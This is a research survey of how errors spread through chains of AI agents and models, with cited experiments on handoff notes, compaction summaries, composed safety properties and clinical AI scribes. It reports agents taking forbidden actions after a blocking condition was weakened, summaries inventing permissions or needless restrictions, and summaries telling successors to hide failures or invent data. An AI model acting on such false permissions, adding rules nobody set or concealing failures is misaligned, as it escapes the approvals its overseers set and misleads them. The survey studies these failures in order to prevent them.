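Agents also lose information about their uncertainty whenever they have to commit to one action. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent choosing among three search queries. It assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. It sends the top query both times, so the search tool receives the same text even though the second choice is almost a three-way tie. The entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.335 bits in the first case and 1.581 bits in the second, compared with 1.585 for a perfect tie.

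A downstream agent can try to judge how reliable the query is, but if it sees only the query, it must reach the same judgment in both cases. Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering, in which a shaky decision is passed on in a clean format, such as a valid search query or a completed form, and the next component relies on it too much.

Researchers tested which kinds of handoff preserve information about a model's uncertainty. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using web search, and the researchers labeled the model uncertain when its answers differed a lot in meaning. A second component then had to identify the uncertain cases. With only the final answer, it had an AUC of 0.618, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a confidence score raised this to 0.667, and adding a written description of the uncertainty raised it to 0.785. Adding the model's hidden states,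 the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, gave 0.874.

These figures come from a weak model that gave about eight different answers, on average, in 20 attempts at the same question. A model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. Detecting doubt is useful only if the receiver then acts better as a result.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, looked at that next step. A sender saw private evidence and formed a set of candidate answers. A receiver got the sender's handoff and some new public evidence, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared several handoffs using the same model, Qwen3-8B:

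| Questions | Right before the handoff | Right after passing probabilities only | Right after passing a text summary | Right after passing alternatives with hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (1,000, yes/no) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480, yes/no) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics (314, multiple choice) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512, open-ended) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

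The probabilities-only handoff gave the receiver the probability of each answer but not the reasons behind it. For a yes/no question, this amounts to a single confidence score. This handoff helped on BoolQ, where much of the gain probably came from the new evidence, but hardly at all on the other datasets. The full method, which also passed hidden-state information about each candidate answer, did best on all four datasets.

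A confidence score can show the receiver that an answer is doubtful, but not which other answer might be right. In one case, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, the sender gave 91.6% to option D of a statistics question and 5.1% to option B, the correct answer. A handoff of "D, 92% confident" would have left out B. Because the receiver had all the options, it could raise its support for B to 76.9% after a worked derivation and 87.3% after a check.

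The text summary may be the more interesting result for most practical purposes. This 128-token note (roughly 100 words) on the sender's evidence produced 44 of the 59 extra right answers that the full method had over sending probabilities on BoolQ, and 32 of 41 on StrategyQA. Any model can read such a note. Passing hidden states requires access to a model's internals and a receiver trained for that particular model, which rules it out between most commercial products.

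### Summaries of summaries

A short note can therefore convey a lot if its writer has the evidence at hand, but in a long chain the writer often has only the previous note.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured the loss using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to work out that two of the lamps show the right settings for the dials. Agents given no information about the rules almost always fail. Agents given the rules in a 300-character note almost always succeed, so that length is enough for everything they need.

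Liu compared two setups. In one, a single agent played eight games with its whole history in view. In the other, a chain of eight agents each played one game and passed on a 300-character note. All six models did worse in the chain. The eighth agent scored about as well as the single agent had after 2.5 to 4.1 games, depending on the model.

Liu tested the changes that occur at each handoff separately, using the ten games where each of three models had lost the most. When every new agent received the complete record of earlier games instead of a note, the chain did about as well as the single agent, so changing agents was harmless in itself. In another version, the players still received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could consult the full record. This recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. For Terra, squeezing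 the record into 300 characters even once did about as much harm as the repeated summarizing.

Liu's explanation is that a note contains conclusions, and some conclusions need evidence from several games. Suppose a lamp blinks just before one game ends. The agent has no reason to think this matters, so it leaves it out of its note. Three games later, another agent sees the same thing, but no agent can compare the two observations because no record of the first remains. The chains' notes fit this account. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too almost 90% of the time, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only about 15% of the time.

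Wrong claims also persisted. GPT-6.1 Sol's next note repeated them in 60% of cases and corrected them in 16%, while GPT-6 Astra's repeated them in 49% and corrected them in 20%. A successor with only the note can't check whether a claim came from one unlucky game or seven consistent ones.

Asking for better notes did little to fix this. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost the most in the chain, ordinary notes led to an average score of 1.65 out of 5. Asking the writer to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open led to 1.57. Giving the writer the record raised the average to 3.47 with notes of the same length. Longer notes of 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, probably because they had room for raw observations, but asking their writers to mark which rules they had verified brought no further improvement (3.49). Liu did not test structured provenance fields stored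 outside the note.

### Requirements that turn into remarks

The agents in Liu's games had to discover the rules. In many workplaces somebody has already written them down, and the handoff only has to pass them on. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with invented office tasks similar to the supplier example. Each task contained a blocking condition with four fields:

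- the stop status, meaning that the action must not go ahead yet
- the prerequisite, such as a security approval
- the responsible authority, who can give that approval
- the fallback, meaning what to do in the meantime, such as requesting approval

A reviewer with the full record correctly identified the condition in all 1,296 episodes, which covered six model configurations, so none of the failures came from missing it. In each episode, a generator then wrote a handoff, and an executor that saw the handoff and the goal, but not the policy, chose an action from a fixed list.

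In 336 control episodes, the handoff passed on the condition directly. In the other episodes, the generator wrote the handoff under ordinary pressure, such as a need for brevity or an existing plan. Sun and colleagues counted a condition as weakened if the handoff presented it as a caveat, put it off, or omitted fields the executor needed.

| What happened in the handoff | Episodes | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
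| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passed on the condition directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it within a fixed structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later owner to settle | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted the condition into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |

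Four other variants weakened the condition in 34% to 50% of episodes.

The amount of damage to a handoff's text is a poor guide to the harm that follows. Repeated compression did the most damage, but leaving the approval to a later owner led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. In those handoffs, a named duty, such as getting approval from the security team, became an optional check for the next agent.

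The repeated compression was only simulated, with the model writing out a sequence of stages and the final note in one response. The executor was also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking. An executor with more cautious instructions would have taken fewer forbidden actions, so the rates of weakening are more reliable than the rates of forbidden actions.

Those rates depend on an automatic checker, which partly relied on the generator's own labels. To test the checker, Sun and colleagues asked five other models to judge 240 handoffs without telling them how each one was produced. By majority vote, the judges found the condition weakened in 1.6% of the handoffs meant to preserve it and 90.4% of the rest. The judges and the checker agreed only 65% of the time on whether a handoff still identified the responsible authority, so figures for that field are less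 reliable.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of restoring the missing fields by running 64 handoffs, almost all of them damaged, through two executor setups. Before the fields were restored, the executors recognized the blocking condition in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognized the condition in 99.2% of runs and never took the forbidden action.

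A separate test restored one field at a time. With no fields restored, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Restoring only the prerequisite, so that the handoff clearly mentioned the missing approval, lowered the rate only to 73.4%. Restoring only the stop status, which made clear that executors had to stop, lowered it to zero.

### Correct actions after damaged handoffs

Developers often test a chain of agents by checking whether it does the right thing at the end. Sun and colleagues show that this test can miss damage to the handoffs between agents. They kept the same 64 handoffs but told the executor to check for visible authorization before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter instructions brought them down to zero. Because the handoffs were unchanged, 95.3% of them were still damaged.

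This chain is safe when judged by its final actions, but that safety depends on the last executor's check, much as the accuracy of the hospital's flags depended on the nurse. If another agent without such a check uses the same note to make a plan or update a memory file, the damage to the note carries over into that plan or file, and the good test result would not apply.

A test of final actions can also give a warning too late. In another set of 48 episodes per method, light summarizing weakened the condition in a quarter of handoffs without causing any forbidden actions. Ordinary handoffs weakened it every time, and 54.2% led to a forbidden action. Someone watching only the actions would have seen nothing wrong at the first stage. (The ordinary handoffs also had more steps and a different format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.)

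Authorization checks stopped nearly every bad action here. Their weakness is that each new agent needs one, while a repaired handoff helps every agent that reads it.

### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

Summaries sometimes add conditions as well as drop them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured this in record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger of which actions the rules allowed, which they forbade and which needed approval. At compaction, partway through the task, the model wrote a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continued from it without the history or even the user's original request.

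Of Qwen3-8B's 1,044 summaries, 1.2% contained a restriction that contradicted the ledger, and 0.1% contained a false permission. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3% of 1,094 summaries. The real rates could be higher, because the two AI readers used to confirm these cases were given only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged.

The false permissions often involved a lost source. Chu traced 42 of them. Of these, 21 followed a comment by someone with no power to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval", and 18 followed an approval that was later withdrawn. At step 1 of one task, someone approved renaming a folder, then withdrew the approval at step 3. The summary kept the approval and a condition about a maintenance window but left out the withdrawal. The next copy of the model renamed the folder in two of four runs.

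Chu tested whether such sentences caused the unauthorized actions by rerunning the successors from the same point with the false permission replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. There were 25 when Chu replaced unrelated sentences instead, and none when the successors had the full history. Chu chose to pool these runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

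Adding the truth to a summary was much less effective than removing the falsehood. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, successor agents took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. Removing the planted sentence cut this to 1, while leaving it in and appending the correct permissions cut it only to 42.

False restrictions are less dangerous, but they lead agents to ask for confirmation they don't need. The evidence that the sentence stating the restriction affects these requests is weak. In Chu's preplanned test, removing it reduced confirmation requests from 126 to 119 out of 148 runs, which could easily be chance. A follow-up found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 out of 156, but the result depended heavily on a few task templates.

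The likely reason is that most of these restrictions arose from a misunderstanding. An agent would ask to publish a document in the wrong place, be refused, and then write in its summary that publishing needed approval. Deleting that sentence didn't tell the next agent where it could publish. Rewriting it to name the allowed place cut requests from 197 to 48 out of 236 runs.

Many other false restrictions seem to have started with a vague line in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. This fix suits tasks where the rules name every required approval, but it could discourage agents from asking when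 they should if some requirements are unwritten.

### Synthetic tasks and small models

The tasks in these experiments are artificial, because measuring the loss of a condition requires knowing exactly what the condition was. This can exaggerate the problem. Sun's executors could not look up the policy, and Chu's successors could not see the user's request. A deployed agent can often reopen a file or ask someone, and Liu found that giving the record to whoever writes the summary prevents much of the loss. The percentages therefore don't measure how often real workplaces lose a condition. Peters and Chin-Yee's study is less artificial, because it used published research and the leading chatbots of the time.

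Many of the models were also small or are now out of date, and results varied greatly between them. Across all experimental conditions, including the controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning weakened the blocking condition in 64.8% of Sun's episodes and took the forbidden action in 58.3%. In a smaller validation set, GPT-5.4 without reasoning weakened it in 2.9% of episodes and never took the forbidden action. It is still unclear whether better models will solve the problem, because GPT-5.4 did worse with reasoning, at 17.6% on both measures, and each version had only 68 episodes.

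Liu's results give a more specific reason to doubt that stronger models will be enough. GPT-6 Astra lost less in the chain than most weaker models, but it still lost 19% of what a single agent gained from experience. Its losses came mainly in games it could only just learn. Weaker models had nothing to pass on in many of those games, and lost more in games that were easy for GPT-6 Astra. If this pattern holds outside the games, better models will hand over today's tasks reliably but have trouble with the harder ones that people start giving them.

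It is unclear whether Chu's false permissions matter at such low rates. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, produced them in only 0.2% of summaries, and neither of its two cases led to an unauthorized action. But long tasks involve many summaries. At gpt-oss-20b's rate of 1.3%, a task with 20 summaries would have about a 23% chance of at least one false permission if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because most came from a few kinds of task, so the risk would be higher in those tasks and lower in others.

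Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory tasks. Chu cites two reports in which OpenAI describes similar faults in summaries its models wrote during training. In one case, a successor obeyed task restrictions that its predecessor had made up. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. It reported that better grading of the models' behavior lowered the rate in later training runs.

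## Why separately tested parts do not add up to a safe system

Suppose a chain has five stages, each of which fails on 5% of cases in its own test, and one failure anywhere spoils the final result. If all five stages fail on the same cases, the chain fails on 5% of them. If no two stages ever fail on the same case, the chain fails on 25%. If the failures are independent, all five stages succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chain fails 22.6% of the time. (A real chain can do better if later stages catch earlier mistakes, as the nurse did in the hospital example.)

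These figures hold only if each stage still fails 5% of the time on the inputs it receives from the previous stage. A team might test its model on doctors' notes, but in the chain the model receives another model's summaries. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, point out that a downstream model's inputs depend on the upstream models as well as the test data, so those inputs can change even when the test set stays fixed. Suppose all five stages fail 5% of the time in testing. If the first stage keeps that rate in the chain but the other four fail on 15% of the inputs they receive, the chain fails 50.4% of the time when failures are independent, and 65% of the time at worst.

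The order in which agents act and the wording of their outputs can both change a system's decisions. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four language-model agents judge invented credit applications in turn, as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. They tried all 24 orders of the same agents on the same applications. The approval rate varied by at least 28 percentage points with a small model and at least 14 with a 70-billion-parameter model. (The paper gives more than one figure for each range, and these are the lower ones.) When an earlier agent used hedged language such as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later risk managers denied 23% more applications than when they read the same data in neutral words.

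Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents are connected, not on the size of the model. Their results only partly support this. Having the agents vote separately, with a judge model combining the votes, removed the effect of order. But the small judge approved about 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The 70-billion-parameter version approved 75% of low-credit applicants and 90% of high-credit ones. The arrangement was the same, so the model mattered too.

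### Two harmless parts and a forbidden result

A system can also fail when every part works as it did in its test. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in a simple model of AI components. Each component has some capabilities, and rules specify which combinations of capabilities make another one available. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a component is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never makes a forbidden one available.

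The simplest case has two capabilities, A and B, and one forbidden result, F. The only way to produce F is to combine A and B. A component with just one of these capabilities is safe, but a system that joins the two components can produce F. For example, A might be the ability to read customer files, B the ability to send email outside the company, and F a leak of customer data. A tester who examined either component alone would correctly find that it could not leak the files.

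This failure requires a rule that needs at least two capabilities together. If every rule needed just one, one of the parts could already reach anything the joined system could, and testing each part would be enough. Spera therefore looked for joint dependencies in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, and found them in 42.6%. The share was 47.4% in the public benchmark ToolBench and 36.5% in another, TaskBench.

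Most joint dependencies are harmless. In Spera's example, a travel assistant can work out the best price only once it has the flights, the hotels and the user's profile. The 42.6% is therefore the share of tasks with the structure that the theorem requires, not a rate of safety failures. It is also provisional, because an automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, with only a 10% sample checked by hand, and Spera's planned replication on two other benchmarks was still pending.

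Spera writes that the underlying fact is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians knew it, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain access that no single permission gives them. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI agents and propose a way to check them. Developers would compute the smallest unsafe combinations in advance, then quickly check any proposed team of agents against that list. Someone has to know all the rules first, and computing the list can take impractically long for large systems. Spera works at Minerva CQ, a customer-service AI company, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there is a commercial interest in concluding that checking components separately is not enough.

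A stricter design rule can guarantee safety, so Spera goes too far in claiming that better component design cannot fix the problem. The theorem rules out a guarantee when developers check only whether each component can reach a forbidden result by itself. Under the stricter rule, every component may use only capabilities from one shared list, and a system with the whole list must be safe. Every combination of those components is then safe too. This rule could be restrictive, because the list would have to leave out either A or B. In the example, either no agent in the company could read customer files or none could send email outside the company.

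### Privacy adds up, fairness does not

Some guarantees do still hold when parts are combined. One is differential privacy, which applies to statistics about a group of people. The publisher adds random noise so that any published result is about equally likely with or without any one person's record. A number called ε (epsilon) limits the difference, so that including or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

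Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy count of sepsis cases with a privacy loss (ε) of 0.5, and later a noisy count of deaths with fresh noise and a privacy loss of 0.3. One patient's record can change the probability of the first result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, and of the second by at most e^0.3, or about 1.35. The probability of both results is the product of their separate probabilities, so one record can change it by a factor of at most e^0.5 × e^0.3 = e^0.8, or about 2.23. The combined privacy loss is therefore 0.8, the sum of the two.

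*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing up a financial budget. A lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describes a program that subtracts each query's ε from the total and refuses any query whose ε exceeds what is left. Dividing the total makes each answer less accurate. If ten queries share a total of 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and with the standard type of noise, each count is off by about ten patients on average instead of one.

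The guarantee also holds when another system reuses the output. Gaboardi's *Differential Privacy* lists as a basic property that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the records, is still private with the same ε. A bed-planning program could use the noisy sepsis count in any calculation without reducing the patients' privacy. It would still have to account for the noise to plan sensibly, because the guarantee covers privacy and not accuracy. The hospital also has to track every release from the same records, because the total ε it calculates will be too low if it misses one.

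Parts that are each fair do not necessarily make a fair system. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mainly uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. One of its examples is a website with space for one ad, where an employer and a seller of household goods compete to advertise to each visitor.

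Suppose a new parent and another visitor to a website are equally qualified for a job. The employer bids to show each of them its ad with a probability of 80%. A household-goods seller bids for the parent 75% of the time and for the other visitor 25% of the time, which is fair for its own task if new parents are that much more likely to buy. When both advertisers bid, the seller outbids the employer. The parent therefore sees the job ad with probability 0.25 × 0.80, or 20%, and the other visitor with probability 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. The website shows the job ad unfairly even though each advertiser bids fairly for its own task.

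Dwork and Ilvento prove that changing the rule for choosing between competing bids does not solve the problem in general. For any rule, and any two tasks that each distinguish between some people, there are fair advertisers whose combination is unfair. Their remedy is to draw lots for the space before either advertiser decides whether to bid. With an even draw, each visitor sees the job ad 40% of the time. But the space stays empty when the advertiser that won the draw doesn't want that visitor.

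The employer can't easily fix the problem alone. If it notices that its ad reaches too few women, it might bid more for women in general. The ad would then reach more of the women whom the household-goods seller isn't pursuing, so it may reach men and women equally while mothers still don't see it. To notice this, the employer would need data on who is a parent, which it may not be allowed to collect.

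Group averages can mislead in other ways. Suppose everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance each time they apply, while half of another group has a 100% chance and the other half 50%. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, the first group's average rises to 93.75% and the second's to 87.5%. The system would now fail a test for equal group averages, even though the largest gap between two people has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair can form a fair system, so testing the parts alone can't establish whether a system is fair.

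Privacy and fairness behave differently because their definitions cover different things. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from an output, however they process it later. A fairness test of the employer covers only the employer's bids, but job seekers are affected by which ad appears, and that also depends on the other advertiser.

### Better parts, worse systems

Improving one part of a system can make the whole system less accurate. One way this happens is through correction cascades, in which teams stack small corrective models on another team's score. In the hospital example, suppose the sepsis model predicts an average risk of 6% for routine patients, of whom 1% develop sepsis, and a downstream team's corrective model subtracts five percentage points. Later the sepsis model's owners improve it, and its average prediction for these patients falls to 3%. Its error has shrunk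 from five points to two, but the downstream average, which used to be exactly right, is now −2%, three points too low.

In a longer stack, each correction depends on the errors of all the models below it. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can lead to an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the system worse. They recommend teaching the original model to distinguish between its uses, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model for the new use. Tukur and colleagues use "correction cascade" more broadly, for any fix to a model that causes new defects elsewhere.

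Chains of language-model agents have a similar problem. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an insurance workflow in which agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another. The design was logical, but changing one step could mean validating the whole chain again.

Retraining the small correction model would repair the sepsis example. Wu and colleagues show that retraining is not always enough, using a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model compares the images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, which gives its distance. Other models use the distances to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained the distance model in a new way that cut its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors on its output. They measured the detectors by average precision, where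 higher is better:

| Detector | Original distance model | Improved distance model | Perfect distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four detectors got worse. For cars, the likely reason is that the error measure gave more weight to nearby objects, which shift most between the two images. Training the model to predict the shifts therefore made it better at close range and worse at long range, and most cars in the data were fairly far away.

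The pedestrian result is stranger because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the distance model had improved. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians farther away, whose shapes had probably become noisier, which may have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the improved distance model helped both. Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.53 to 34.20, slightly below its original score of 34.42.

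These results come from one dataset, and the losses for cars were only about one point. Perfect distances would have raised every score by at least 19 points, so better upstream models can clearly help, and Wu and colleagues accept that they often do. Their result shows that a lower error upstream is not enough to establish this. (In clinical AI, too, a diagnosis system built from the best agent for each step has done worse than a rival.)

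Improving one model can also remove information that the rest of the system relied on. Suppose two models classify the same scans as normal or abnormal. One is wrong on 10% of scans and the other on a different 5%, and a doctor reviews every scan on which they disagree. The doctor sees all the errors. Then an update makes the weaker model identical to the stronger one, which halves its error rate. The models now always agree, no scans go to the doctor, and 5% of the results are wrong. Sculley and colleagues warn about this in systems that combine several models, because these often work well only when the models make different mistakes.

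### Updates that fail only together

Some agents now update their harness, the software around the language model, based on how earlier tasks went. The harness includes stored memories, instructions, reusable skills and tools, and changing these as the agent works gives its parts many more chances to interact badly. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether updates that are safe separately stay safe together.

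Their introductory example looks much like Spera's smallest case. One update adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. An existing rule gives the group access to stored accounts. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the account, but the two together do.

Zhang and colleagues used published methods to generate updates for an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B. For each task and pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They kept only the cases in which the first three runs were safe and each update alone left the agent able to do its job. They then checked the fourth run for safety violations and examined the agent's actions to confirm that the combination caused them. For groups of three updates, they required the agent to be safe with no updates, with each update alone and with each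 pair.

| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Failed as a pair | Triples tested | Failed only as a triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | – | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In the 18 failures that involved three updates, a developer could have tested each update alone and every pair together without finding anything wrong. Nobody had attacked the agent or designed the updates to cause harm.

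These results show that such failures occur without an attacker, but the percentages don't estimate how often they happen in real products. The AgentDojo tasks were all versions of one refund calculation, and the 157 cases involved at most ten different pairs of updates, so the 22 failures may come from a few bad combinations. In Agent Security Bench, using the new tool could always have serious consequences, such as shutting down a system. All the results come from one fairly small model.

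Accepting several updates at once can also do lasting damage. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects faked medical images and revises itself in rounds. In one run, it accepted seven changes together, each safe on its own. It had previously been better at recognizing fakes than real images, but afterward it recognized 94% of real images and only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds did not restore the earlier balance.

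### Testing every combination

One response is to count only tests of the whole system. Bajaj and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that developers should have to show that a system of agents behaves reliably under different arrangements before deploying it. The evidence on fairness and self-updating agents supports them, since no amount of testing the parts separately would have found those failures.

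Testing every combination of components is difficult because there are so many. With three kinds of component and n versions of each, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 3n² + n³ combinations of two or three components. That is 1,300 for ten versions of each and just over a million for 100. At ten versions of each, adding one more version of one component creates 120 new combinations. To be 95% confident that a combination fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing all 1,300 combinations to that standard would take nearly four million runs.

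Developers usually need to test only the combination they are about to deploy, which is much more manageable. But such a test covers only the interactions that its tasks trigger. Zhang and colleagues tried an existing method that re-evaluates the whole harness after each update, and it still missed 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures. A test of the whole system can also go out of date. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* points out that many companies rent their models, and that an instruction that worked reliably may have a different effect after a vendor's update.

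Checks while the system is running can catch some of what testing misses. Checking every action left only one of the 22 failures, but added about 104 seconds per task. Zhang and colleagues' method records groups of updates that might interact, and checks an action only when every update in a group is active. It left two failures and added about 33 seconds per task. This is promising, but they evaluated the method on the same cases in which they had found the failures, and it can miss interactions that are not in its record.

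Tests of separate parts are still useful because they take little effort to run and can show which part is faulty. Their results can also be combined when the property adds up, as privacy loss does, or when contracts between the parts specify what each one assumes and those assumptions are checked. For most other safety properties, testing the whole system is necessary but not sufficient. The number of possible combinations is a reason to limit which parts can interact, not to skip the test.

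A whole-system test may also reveal a failure without explaining it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, therefore propose examining the cascade, meaning how effects build up as components act on one another's outputs. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and another model writes a response to that crisis. Each component may have done its job reasonably well, but a moment of stress ends in a formal report.

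Auditors would evaluate a cascade by tracing how data changes at each handoff, repeating the test with different configurations, and checking whether safety filters still work once other components have altered their inputs. Neumann and Singh intend this to complement tests of models, and they have not yet tried it on a real system. The main obstacle is access, because the employer, the outside service and the company that supplies the model each see only the components they run. An auditor needs information from all three to follow the employee's message from start to finish.

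## Clinical chains: notes, risk scores and diagnostic agents

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, report that about 30% of physician practices use one. At one large healthcare system, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. Topaz and colleagues put the error rate of modern scribes at roughly 1% to 3%, compared with 7% to 11% for older dictation software. The figure for scribes is hard to interpret because some studies count only invented facts and others also count omissions.

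These rates describe new notes. Other people and programs may then use a note for years, and they can't tell that software wrote it unless the record labels it.

### After the doctor signs

Suppose a patient comes in about a sore knee and mentions getting out of breath on the stairs. The scribe drafts an accurate account of the knee but leaves out the breathlessness. The doctor, who is running late, sees nothing wrong with the draft and signs it.

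A month later, another doctor copies this note forward to start a new one, so the record contains two notes that don't mention breathlessness. When the knee gets worse, a program condenses the notes into a referral, and the surgeon plans an operation for someone whose heart and lungs appear healthy. A billing coder, who sees only the notes, enters codes for a knee problem. The health system's risk model uses those codes, which show no heart or lung disease, and ranks the patient as low-risk.

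This patient is invented, but *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes all of these routes and notes that copied text was spreading errors through health records before AI scribes arrived. The surgeon, the coder and the risk model all read the note correctly, but they had only the text. The first doctor had heard the conversation and could have remembered the stairs.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because nothing in the note points to them. A doctor may remember not doing a lung examination that the scribe invented, and a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose. To find an omission, a reviewer has to start from the conversation and look for each point in the note, which requires a recording or a very good memory. Some scribes, including Amazon's, link the note to the matching parts of the transcript. These links help a reviewer check what the note contains, but they don't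 reveal symptoms that were left out.

Software can also turn missing information into a false statement. A risk model with an input for breathlessness needs a value for every patient, and a developer may well enter "no" for anyone whose notes don't mention it.

Notes written by people leave things out too. Topaz and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which about half of the problems that patients and nurses discussed never reached the record, sometimes because the nurses didn't think them serious enough. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, therefore argue against simply asking whether AI notes are better or worse than human ones. They suggest that a scribe's errors may be more alike from one note to the next and harder to spot. They have little data on this, but it would matter for a risk model, because a scribe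 that regularly drops the same kind of symptom shifts all the scores in one direction, while different doctors' random slips partly cancel out over thousands of patients.

### Errors that start with an interpreter

An error can also enter before the scribe writes anything. For *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five short medical visits in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out the scripts as patient, clinician and interpreter, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes.

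| Interpreter's mistake | Number in the scripts | Carried into scribe A's notes | Carried into scribe B's notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left something out | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Changed something | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Added something | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 12 |

Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through most often, in 8 of 10 cases for scribe A and all 10 for scribe B. For the clinician's words, the figures were 3 and 2 out of 10.

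In one visit, the patient described poor hearing and a ringing in the right ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. Scribe A wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems", recording a reported symptom as absent. In another visit, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes recorded that the patient had denied black stools as well.

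A clinician who spoke no Spanish would probably approve that note, since it matches what they asked and the answer that came back. They might also remove a correct entry. Scribe A correctly recorded a child's wheezing, which a caregiver had mentioned in Spanish and the interpreter had left out, but the clinician could think the software had made it up.

Keeping a mistake out of the note does not always protect the patient. One interpreter changed "every 6 hours" to "every 4 hours" in the Tylenol instructions. Both scribes wrote "every 6 hours", so the researchers counted the error as stopped. But the patient would still have gone home with the wrong instructions, and the record would not have shown the error to anyone who checked it later.

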